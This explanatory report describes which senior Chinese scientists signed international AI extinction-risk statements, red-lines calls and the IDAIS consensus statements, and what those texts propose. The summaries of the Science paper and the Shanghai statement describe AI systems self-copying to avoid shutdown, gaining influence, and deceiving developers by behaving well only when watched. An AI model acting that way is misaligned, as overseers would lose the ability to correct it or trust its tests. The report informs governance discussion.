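# Chinese scientists' endorsements of AI extinction-risk statements and red lines

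## Who are the Chinese scientists, and what have they been signing?

Since 2023, a small group of senior Chinese scientists and governance scholars has signed a series of international documents about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In some, they warn that AI could drive humanity to extinction, and in others, they propose limits that no AI developer should cross. The best-known Chinese signatories are Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Fu Ying. Two of them sit on the expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance.

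These signatures are surprising because the Chinese government wants AI to develop quickly. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, found that Chinese leaders had voiced concern about AI safety but put innovation first, for the sake of economic growth. Senior advisers still defended these priorities at the end of 2026. A forum on AI governance met in Hong Kong on 2 December (谢, 2026, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, Xinhua, the state news agency). Its speakers discussed recent calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US developers, to slow the most advanced work. Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, replied that "Development is paramount" (*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*,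 Free Press Journal). Xue Lan, who moderated that session, has himself signed warnings about extreme risks from AI.

In June 2024 China's president, Xi Jinping, sent Yao a letter praising his service to the country, as Ling reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The next month Yao told a large AI conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The warning did him no visible harm, and Xi has since used some of the same vocabulary. In July 2026 Xi called for constant improvement of the measures that prevent AI from escaping human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, opens with that remark.

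The leadership may share the scientists' worry but rank it below growth. The signatures may also put very little burden on the state and give Chinese experts a place in international discussions. In February 2025, several of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing supports the association mainly to take part in global governance, but they also think it might already be influencing Xi's thinking.

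### The five main figures

Only some of the five are scientists. Yao, Zhang and Zeng are computer scientists, Xue is a public policy scholar, and Fu is a former diplomat.

Andrew Yao, one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on the dangers of AI, is a theorist who made his name in cryptography and quantum computing. He taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, and in 2000 he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. According to his university CV, *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, he moved to Tsinghua University in Beijing in September 2004. He became dean of its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences in January 2011 and has also headed its College of AI since April 2024. The CV lists no government office, and much of his influence comes through his students, some of whom founded the software company Megvii and the self-driving company Pony.ai, as TIME (2024)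 noted. Tsinghua says the new college aims for major breakthroughs in the foundations of AI.

Zhang Ya-Qin, who researches digital video and AI, worked at Microsoft from 1998 to 2014, where he ran the company's Asian research laboratory and chaired its Chinese business. He was then president of the Chinese search company Baidu until 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *Zhang Ya-Qin*. In 2020 he became the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. His Tsinghua staff profile, *Ya-Qin Zhang*, also lists foreign membership of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and seats on the boards of four public companies, but no role advising the Chinese government. He was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risks led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

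Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics and safety. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi ZENG* (2025) lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a city-level body, and as founding director of a Beijing laboratory for "superalignment" (research on keeping AI that is more capable than humans in line with human intentions). He still led the institute in November 2025 (Yenching Academy, *Zeng Yi*, 2025). He holds an official seat on the national AI governance committee and has also been a member of the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term.

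Xue Lan holds a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University, and from 2000 to 2018 he helped lead Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, finally as its dean. He is now dean of Schwarzman College, an international master's programme at Tsinghua, and of the university's Institute for AI International Governance. He has the most direct access to government of the five, judging by his titles. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), a profile from July, lists him as director of the national expert committee on AI governance, on which Zeng also sits. The University of Hong Kong also introduces him as a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021 the expert committee, chaired by Xue, issued ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times.

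Extinction is not Xue's usual subject, however. In a speech published in translation in *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), from Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, he asked why society has been slow to put AI to use. He compared today's language models to the engines of the first cars, which needed roads, insurance and traffic rules before they changed daily life. He wanted humans to keep ultimate authority over AI at work, but he did not mention extinction.

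Fu Ying joined the foreign ministry in 1978. She was ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, and then a vice minister from 2009 to 2013. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Fu Ying*, she chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, from 2013 to 2018, and was its vice-chair until 2023. She is the founding chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with US think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 she led the development of a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable.

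The five hold posts that overlap a good deal. Four of them work at Tsinghua. Yao chairs the academic committee of Xue's institute, according to Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, and an older profile of Zeng at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre, lists him as the same institute's chief scientist for AI ethics and governance. Their five names on one text are therefore weaker evidence about Chinese scientists in general than five names from unconnected institutions would be.

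### The basic terms

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of every human. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers harm on the scale of a whole society, such as an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure or the release of a pathogen that AI helped design. A person can therefore sign a warning about catastrophe without believing that extinction is likely, or even possible.

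Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system on the frontier this year may be ordinary the next. Experts usually associate catastrophic risks with these systems because more capable systems can help attackers more and are harder to supervise.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In misuse, the system does exactly what a malicious person wants. Yao referred to both in his Shanghai speech, saying that destruction could come from the nature of the computer or from bad actors. The distinction matters for policy because a government can worry a great deal about terrorists using AI and very little about losing control of it.

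Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Zeng is concerned that nobody knows how to make it safe. In spring 2026, on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no scientific evidence that such a system could be kept from posing a catastrophic risk, and no practical method for doing so.

A red line is a behaviour or use of AI that the signatories believe nobody should ever permit. One example is an AI system copying itself without human approval. Unlike an ordinary safety standard, a red line applies regardless of the benefits of crossing it.

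An unofficial dialogue is a series of talks between experts who do not negotiate for their governments. Diplomats often call this "Track 2", to distinguish it from official "Track 1" talks. The most important one for this report is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has brought Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. Yao, Zhang, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened the first meeting. Although the talks are unofficial, participants at two of the meetings in China presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials.

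### Three kinds of document

The signatories have put their names to three kinds of document: open letters, negotiated consensus statements and co-authored papers. None is legally binding, and none is an official text like the Bletchley Declaration, which the Chinese government signed at a summit in the United Kingdom in November 2023. Each kind commits a signatory to something different.

An organisation writes an open letter and then collects signatures. The best-known example is the extinction statement, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published in May 2023. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as it is for pandemics and nuclear war. In *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the Center explains that it kept the text short because people find it difficult to voice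 concern about the most severe risks, and a short text makes this easier. But signatories also commit to very little, since the text gives no probability, date or remedy. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and another who puts it at one in two could both sign in good faith.

Some open letters contain a concrete demand. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute, another US nonprofit, published in March 2023, called on laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A signatory who runs a laboratory can break that demand more easily than a statement of priorities. Open letters can also attract a wide range of people. The initial names on the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* include campaigners for a pause in AI development and Tang Jie, founder of Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds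 frontier models.

Consensus statements are written at meetings. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that participants in the 2026 London session of IDAIS drafted and signed their text over three days. Because participants can object to a sentence before signing, their signatures are better evidence that they accept the exact wording than signatures on a letter someone else wrote. Negotiation also tends to limit the final text to what everyone in the room can accept. The commitments fall mostly on other people. In London, for example, the scientists called on states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse and to coordinate against it, but this recommendation does not bind any government. Signatories risk their reputations, and perhaps some standing at home.

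*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, which Yao and Xue co-authored and *Science* published in May 2024, warns that advanced AI could lead to large-scale misuse or to "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Co-authoring a paper is a heavier intellectual commitment than signing a letter, because academic authors vouch for the reasoning and evidence, and colleagues can attack both in print. But when a paper has a long list of authors, outsiders can't tell who wrote or pressed for which sentence. Like the other forms of endorsement, co-authorship doesn't oblige anyone to act.

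### The documents by date

For the consensus statements, the dates are those of the meetings.

- 22 March 2023: *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.
- 30 May 2023: the extinction statement, an open letter of one sentence.
- 31 October 2023: the Oxford statement, the first IDAIS consensus statement, on coordinated global action for AI safety.
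- 10–11 March 2024: the Beijing statement, the second IDAIS consensus statement, with a list of red lines for AI development.
- 20 May 2024: *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a co-authored paper in *Science*.
- 5–8 September 2024: the Venice statement, the third IDAIS consensus statement, on AI safety as a global public good.
- 22–25 July 2025: the Shanghai statement, the fourth IDAIS consensus statement, on AI systems that deceive their developers.
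- September 2025: the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter for an international agreement on red lines.
- October 2025: the superintelligence statement, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute for a conditional prohibition on developing superintelligence.
- Spring 2026: the London Declaration, the fifth IDAIS consensus statement, on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, which Tsinghua announced on 3 June.

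## Which public letters and papers did each of them sign?

Zhang Ya-Qin signed four of the five letters and papers covered here, more than any of the other four people. Fu Ying is not known to have signed any. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan did not sign the extinction statement, although people often say that Yao did.

In the table, "Yes" means that the person's name is on the document's own list, or that the organiser or another published account names them as a signatory. "No" means that their name is missing from the published list. "No record" is weaker than "No" and applies to letters with hundreds or thousands of signatories. It means that neither the organiser's summary nor the news coverage mentions the person, though they could still be on the full list. The last column covers all five meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and a "Yes" there means that the person signed at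 least one consensus statement.

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | *Managing extreme AI risks* (2023–24) | Red-lines call (September 2025) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | No record | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | No record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No record | Yes |
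| Xue Lan | No record | No | Yes | Yes | No record | Yes |
| Fu Ying | No record | No | No | No record | No record | Yes |

A "No" isn't necessarily a refusal, because organisers decide whom to approach and may never have written to Xue or Fu. The five don't sign as a group. Zeng signed the extinction statement but Yao and Xue did not, and they later co-wrote a paper without him. The red-lines call is the only letter that Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Xue are all known to have signed.

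### Two names that are not on the extinction statement

Signatories of the extinction statement say reducing the risk should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", which avoids ranking AI above nuclear weapons. They don't name anyone who should act or ask any company to slow down, which helps explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign and keep building frontier AI.

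The Center for AI Safety, which wrote the statement and collected the names, listed its Chinese signatories prominently. Zhang is ninth, directly after Bill Gates, Zeng is fifteenth, and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua, is sixteenth. When the statement came out, TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted these three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories, a share of less than 1 percent.

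The list grew afterwards. In October 2024 it had about 690 names, and nine of them belonged to people who gave a post in mainland China or at a Chinese company. The six additional names are:

- Zhang Jianyi, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute
- Cai Hengjin, a computer scientist at Wuhan University and deputy director of a committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence
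- Qin Hongwei, a research director at the AI company SenseTime
- Zhang Hongyi, a research scientist at ByteDance, which owns TikTok
- Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety
- Alvin Wang Graylin, who was China president of the device maker HTC

Nine out of 690 is about 1.3 percent. Counting three more signatories who work at universities in Hong Kong brings the share to 1.7 percent. Both shares depend as much on whom a San Francisco nonprofit could reach as on opinion in China.

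Yao, Xue and Fu are not among the 690. The belief that Yao and Xue signed most likely comes from *Managing extreme AI risks*, a paper they co-wrote, whose preprint came out less than five months after the extinction statement. The paper covers a similar subject and mentions extinction as a possible outcome. At least 15 of its 25 authors had signed the statement, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, and a reader who recognised those names could easily assume that the others had signed too.

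At the end of October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, Yao signed the first consensus statement of the dialogues. Press coverage highlighted its warning of an "existential risk to humanity". This statement is separate from the extinction-risk statement.

Summaries of Chinese opinion may have added to the confusion. In a memo updated in October 2026, MIRI writes that Xue, Zeng and Yao have all expressed concern about the deadly potential of AI that surpasses humans, but it names only Zeng as a signatory of the extinction statement. Shortening this to "all three have warned of extinction" could easily lead to the unsupported claim that all three signed.

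### What Yao, Zhang and Xue did put their names to

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) went much further than the extinction statement. The preprint came out in October 2023, seven months before the paper appeared in *Science*. Four of the 25 authors work in China: Yao, Zhang, Xue and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law. That is 16 percent, by far the largest Chinese share on any of the five texts where the share can be counted.

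The paper begins with the race between companies to build general-purpose systems that can pursue goals on their own. It gives no firm date for their arrival, but says we should take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans across many critical domains within this decade or the next. These systems could end up with goals nobody intended. The reward signal usually fails to capture everything developers want, so a system may learn to satisfy the literal instruction rather than its purpose. Training data also never covers every situation, so a system that behaves well in training may pursue something else in new circumstances.

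The authors describe two ways in which people could lose control of AI. A system might try to gain influence, for example by winning people's trust, acquiring money or copying itself across servers to avoid being shut down. People might also give up control themselves. If AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies will feel pressure to hand it decisions and cut back on human checks, because those that don't will fall behind. The authors think unchecked development could end in large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

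They present this as a possibility, not a forecast, and attach no probability to it. But unlike the signatories of the extinction statement, they explain how it might happen, so critics can challenge each step.

They also call for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, citing estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. They want governments to adopt rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, so that nobody has to agree in advance on how fast the technology will move. They also want outside auditors to have deep access to the most advanced models from the start of development. Developers, they say, should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do, instead of leaving regulators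 to prove the danger.

The authors want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, limit what those systems may do on their own, and halt development and deployment if worrying capabilities appear. Until those rules exist, they want major companies to publish "if-then" commitments, which set out the safety measures a company will take if it finds a particular dangerous capability in its model.

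The paper lists China with the US, the EU and the UK among the governments that have taken positive first steps, but judges that existing plans "fall critically short". Xue, by then a leading adviser to the Chinese government on AI governance, therefore signed a criticism that covers his own government's rules. The criticism is mild because it is spread over so many governments, but it is more pointed than anything in the extinction statement.

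### Two calls to stop

The Future of Life Institute, led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, organised both letters calling on developers to stop something. The 2023 pause letter concerned work that companies were about to do, while the 2025 superintelligence statement concerns a technology that does not yet exist.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that same month, so the threshold would have affected the leading American laboratories first. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that should make systems safe "beyond a reasonable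 doubt".

The signatories wanted developers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, not to stop AI development in general. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and liability for harm caused by AI. They pointed out that society had held back other technologies, such as human cloning.

Zeng is the only one of the five known to have signed the letter, and the evidence for his signature comes from MIRI's memo. The letter has 31,810 signatures, so no meaningful Chinese share can be given, but the earliest names suggest that it was small. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an unofficial copy posted on a blog that March, has none of the five among its first 236 entries. Only one of those entries, for Alfonso Ngan, a materials scientist at Hong Kong University, gives an institution in China. More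 people from China may have signed further down. In April 2023 Zeng and three colleagues surveyed Chinese opinion of the letter. Their report, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), mentions that some Chinese professionals had signed the letter but gives no number.

The superintelligence statement, which the institute released on 22 October 2025, is a single sentence that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The definition of superintelligence in its preamble, which the repost *Statement on Superintelligence* reproduces, covers essentially all cognitive tasks. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call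 for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the term for AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, so a system could meet this definition well before it met the one in the preamble.

The prohibition has no end date, so as written it is much stricter than a six-month pause. But Russell, who signed it, gave a softer reading in the press release, calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describing it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the sentence, because it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how many of them would have to, or who would enforce the prohibition in the meantime.

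The condition on public support is even harder to apply to China. The institute's evidence on public opinion was a poll of Americans, in which 64 percent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The statement doesn't specify whether the Chinese public would also have to agree, or how anyone would determine whether they did.

Yao and Zhang both signed at launch. *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, named them among more than 800 initial signatories. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute newsletter from the end of that month, also lists Yao. The total later passed 134,000. Most signatories are members of the public, so here too the Chinese share would mean little even if it were known.

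There is no confirmation that Xue or Zeng signed. Neither name appears in the organiser's highlights or in the launch coverage, and MIRI's memo lists Zeng's two signatures from 2023 but not this one. Because the list of signatories is so long, these omissions are only moderate evidence that they didn't sign. Zeng has discussed the letter in public. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carries a February interview, prompted by the letter, in which a commentator for *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked him about superintelligence.

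Zeng wanted safety to be the first priority, doubted that today's method of training AI on human feedback would work for superintelligence, and thought it "better to slow down a bit" than to rush. He also wanted the technologically advanced countries to prevent "reckless development" in the absence of rules. These views are close in spirit to the statement, but he did not call for a prohibition, and the article does not mention whether he had signed. His idea of superintelligence was also slightly different. In the interview, he described it as a life-like entity that would develop its own consciousness, whereas the statement defines it only by what a system can do.

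In its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), the Future of Life Institute checked eight leading AI developers for signatures. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, was the only company leader among them who had signed. No leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI had signed, although 15 current employees of US companies had. Nobody had signed from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, the other two Chinese developers. The institute's newsletter names one more executive, Emad Mostaque, who was running the British company Stability AI when he signed the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023.

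This reverses the pattern of 2023, when the heads of three leading Western laboratories signed the extinction statement and the Chinese company staff who signed were mostly researchers. One chief executive's signature is weak evidence about Chinese industry, especially since two of the three Chinese developers on the institute's list had no signatories. But he signed a call to prohibit something that several of his American competitors are openly trying to build.

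### The red-lines call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is the only one of the letters that sets a deadline for governments. It urges them to reach an international political agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, which they launched in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. The call says the red lines should be clear, verifiable and robustly enforced, and should build on existing law and companies' voluntary commitments so that all developers of advanced AI face the same rules.

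More than 300 prominent people have signed. Of the 65 featured on the campaign's main page, four work in China: Zhang, Yao, Zeng and Xue. Tang Jie of Z.ai is on the longer list. Zeng, the only Chinese signatory whom the campaign quotes, wrote that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting", an old phrase from Chinese philosophy. The Chinese organisations that have joined include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zeng's own Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai. Z.ai is one of the few companies among the 90 or so organisations on the list, most of which are nonprofits, research centres and campaign groups.

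The Chinese signatories of the call did not endorse any particular red line. The organisers give examples, but they state that the campaign is not about specific prohibitions, which scientists and diplomats would have to work out, and that their explanations may not reflect every signatory's opinion. One example is a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, which the organisers take from a UNESCO recommendation that all 193 member states adopted. Another is a ban on AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, which they credit to Chinese and American scientists and which resembles a red line in the Beijing statement of 2024. We can infer from Xue's signature that he wants governments to agree on some limits, but not whether he would accept a ban on mass surveillance.

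Governments look almost certain to miss the deadline. The organisers had suggested that states could endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July could then define a fuller set. By December, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries would open talks on a binding treaty. Even this plan was more modest than the call itself, because negotiations would only have started by the end of the year and an agreement with working enforcement would have come later.

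By the middle of 2026 the campaign could report a good deal of talking. It had held six workshops in five countries in six months, with diplomats from more than twenty countries involved, and one of them took place in Delhi during the summit. According to the organisers, participants at every workshop independently arrived at the same six areas of concern:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
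- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

That is some evidence that experts from different countries could agree on a list. But people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already, and the organisers reported no agreement between governments. MIRI's memo of October 2026, which collects signs that China is willing to cooperate on AI governance, doesn't record one either. The nearest thing in it is the November 2024 understanding between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, reached ten months before the campaign began.

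## What did the five dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists agree?

Chinese and Western scientists have signed five consensus statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They have consistently wanted outside checks on the most advanced AI systems, but the danger they emphasise most has changed. In 2023 they warned of an existential risk to humanity. By 2025 their main concern was AI that deceives its developers, and in 2026 it was terrorists and criminals who could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

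### Who runs and pays for the dialogues

Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell convened the first dialogue, but a small American nonprofit, the Safe AI Forum, now runs the series. FAR.AI, a US group that researches AI safety, organised the first meeting with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts private policy discussions (*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, 2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who worked on that meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum within FAR.AI. In May 2025 FAR.AI announced that the forum had become independent (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the forum's board in a personal capacity.

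The forum's known funding, about $1.6 million, comes from American foundations. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on the risks of advanced AI, recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the forum's policy work. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. According to the organisers' record, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, although some people who work at them have signed its statements.

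The agreement may be less impressive than it looks, because an American nonprofit with American funding picks the subject and invites people who are likely to take extreme risks seriously. A consensus among them tells us little about scientists in general. But Yao and Zhang have been conveners from the beginning, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, was a partner for the 2025 meeting, along with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Tsinghua University reported that Heide took a delegation to Yao's college there in March 2026, a month before the London meeting, to discuss AI safety.

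### How participants write a statement

A meeting usually takes two or three days. In Venice in 2024 the scientists began with sessions on early warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. These discussions formed the basis of the statement, according to the organisers' press release, IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). On the second day policymakers and other experts joined them, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The scientists presented the statement, and the group discussed how governments might put it into practice. At the two meetings in China, the audience for the finished text included senior Chinese officials.

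The order matters because politicians and officials see a text that the scientists have already agreed on, so they can't bargain over its wording at the meeting. The drafting is not fully independent of government, though, because the scientists know who is about to read their statement, and Xue, a government adviser, has helped write several of the statements.

Heide had thought about this kind of meeting before he founded the forum. On 31 October 2023, the day the first statement came out, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) published *International AI safety dialogues*, which gives organisers advice based partly on research into earlier unofficial diplomacy. They considered such meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI. In FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang said many governments,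 including China's, had used the statements as a reference when writing policy. He is a convener and gave no example there, so his remark is only weak evidence of influence.

### Oxford, 2023: an existential risk

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The organisers published the statement on 31 October, one day before the Bletchley summit opened, and often give that as the date of the meeting.

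*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, includes the full text in English and Chinese. The 19 signatories thought people could easily bypass the safety filters on existing systems, and that AI might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They warned that future systems might escape human control, and that even systems that did what their designers wanted could destabilise or disempower existing institutions. Taking these dangers together, they concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

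Their proposals were mostly about giving governments more information and more power over developers:

- Anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability would have to register it. This would include copies and modified versions of open-source models.
- Governments would monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents.
- Independent auditors would check the security and safety of frontier models, and developers would share their risk assessments with the authorities.
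- If a system crossed a defined red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately.
- Leading developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and government agencies would fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion.

The signatories also wanted developers of the most advanced models to convince regulators, during training and before release, that a system would not cross the red lines. But they did not define the lines. The registration rule would be hard to apply to open-source models, because anybody can download one, alter it and pass it on without telling the original developer.

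The Chinese version is stronger in places. In English the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk, while in Chinese they believe that it will (将). The Chinese term for existential risk, 生存性风险, literally means a risk to survival. The English version has developers demonstrate safety to regulators' "satisfaction", and the Chinese version has them prove it to obtain regulators' approval, which is closer to a licence. These differences could be accidents of translation, but they are evidence against the suspicion that Chinese signatories use frightening language with foreigners and milder language at home.

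### Which statement did the *Financial Times* report?

As the Bletchley summit opened, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese scientists had joined Western academics in calling for tighter controls on AI than the UK, the US and the EU were proposing. The Chinese news site Dahe (2023) repeated the story the next day. The *Financial Times* was almost certainly describing the Oxford statement, since the extinction statement contains no proposals.

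The newspaper's main details match the Oxford statement much more closely than the other candidate, *Managing extreme AI risks*. The newspaper described a warning about an existential risk in the coming decades, compulsory registration and auditing, and procedures for instant shutdown. It also singled out Yao, who signed the Oxford statement. Yao co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks* too, and that paper came out in the same month as the Oxford meeting and sets a similar spending target.

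The match isn't perfect. The newspaper gave the spending target as 30 percent rather than a third. It also described an international regulatory body, while the signatories asked for an "international coordination process", which is considerably weaker. And it reported that AI "will" pose an existential risk, which agrees with the Chinese version, though a journalist may have dropped the "may" in the English version.

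### Venice, 2024: enforcing the limits

In Beijing in March 2024, participants turned the general call for red lines into a list. In Venice that September, they worked on how governments could enforce them. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, co-hosted the Venice meeting, and its magazine, Noema, published the resulting statement as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

In Venice, the signatories argued that AI safety is a global public good because the risks cross borders, so states should cooperate on it even while they compete elsewhere. Markets and governments tend to supply too little of a public good because it benefits everyone, including people who didn't pay for it. The phrase was already in the Oxford statement, but it became the central argument in Venice. The signatories warned, as Futurism reported, that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for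 all of humanity. They thought AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence was likely within decades and possible much sooner.

IT-Online reported that the signatories proposed emergency preparedness agreements, under which national AI safety authorities would meet and work together on risks that could emerge at any time. An international body would eventually set standards for checking whether each country was enforcing its own rules. Countries could reward compliance and punish violations, for example by making access to their markets depend on compliance. Experts and safety authorities would prepare for accidents with incident reports and contingency plans.

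Each government would adopt a "safety assurance framework" requiring developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that a system they were building or releasing would not cross the Beijing red lines. The signatories also called for research into independent verification, including audits, so that states could trust developers' claims and each other's. *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, lists this alongside support for national AI safety institutes.

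Tying market access to compliance would give the agreement more force than anything in the Oxford statement, because companies that could be shut out of a large foreign market would have a commercial reason to comply. But the penalty works only if countries accept the same evidence of violations, and China and the United States would each have reason to suspect the other of using safety as an excuse to shut out its companies. The proposal therefore depends heavily on verification methods, which the signatories thought needed more research.

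### Shanghai, 2025: AI that deceives

In Oxford, the signatories had warned that future systems might escape human control. At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, they wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples.

A system has the capability to deceive if it can do so when someone instructs or pressures it to, and the propensity to deceive if it tends to do so when nobody asked it to. Propensity matters more for loss of control and is harder to establish. Researchers who test a system in an artificial situation where deception is useful may learn little about how often it would deceive ordinary users.

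Deception also undermines the remedy the scientists had proposed in Oxford and Venice, which was to make developers demonstrate that their systems are safe. Developers would rely largely on tests, and a system that behaves well only while they are watching could pass. In Shanghai the signatories responded by asking governments to require safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

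The scientists also called for "global verifiable red lines", meaning limits that outsiders can check, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. This combined the Beijing list with the verification plans from Venice. They also wanted AI to be "safe by design", with developers building safety in from the beginning instead of trying to correct a powerful system after training it. The organisers' summary sets no date for any of these steps. Safe-by-design systems are a research goal, and a government can't require a method that nobody has yet made to work for the most capable models.

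### London, 2026: attackers with AI

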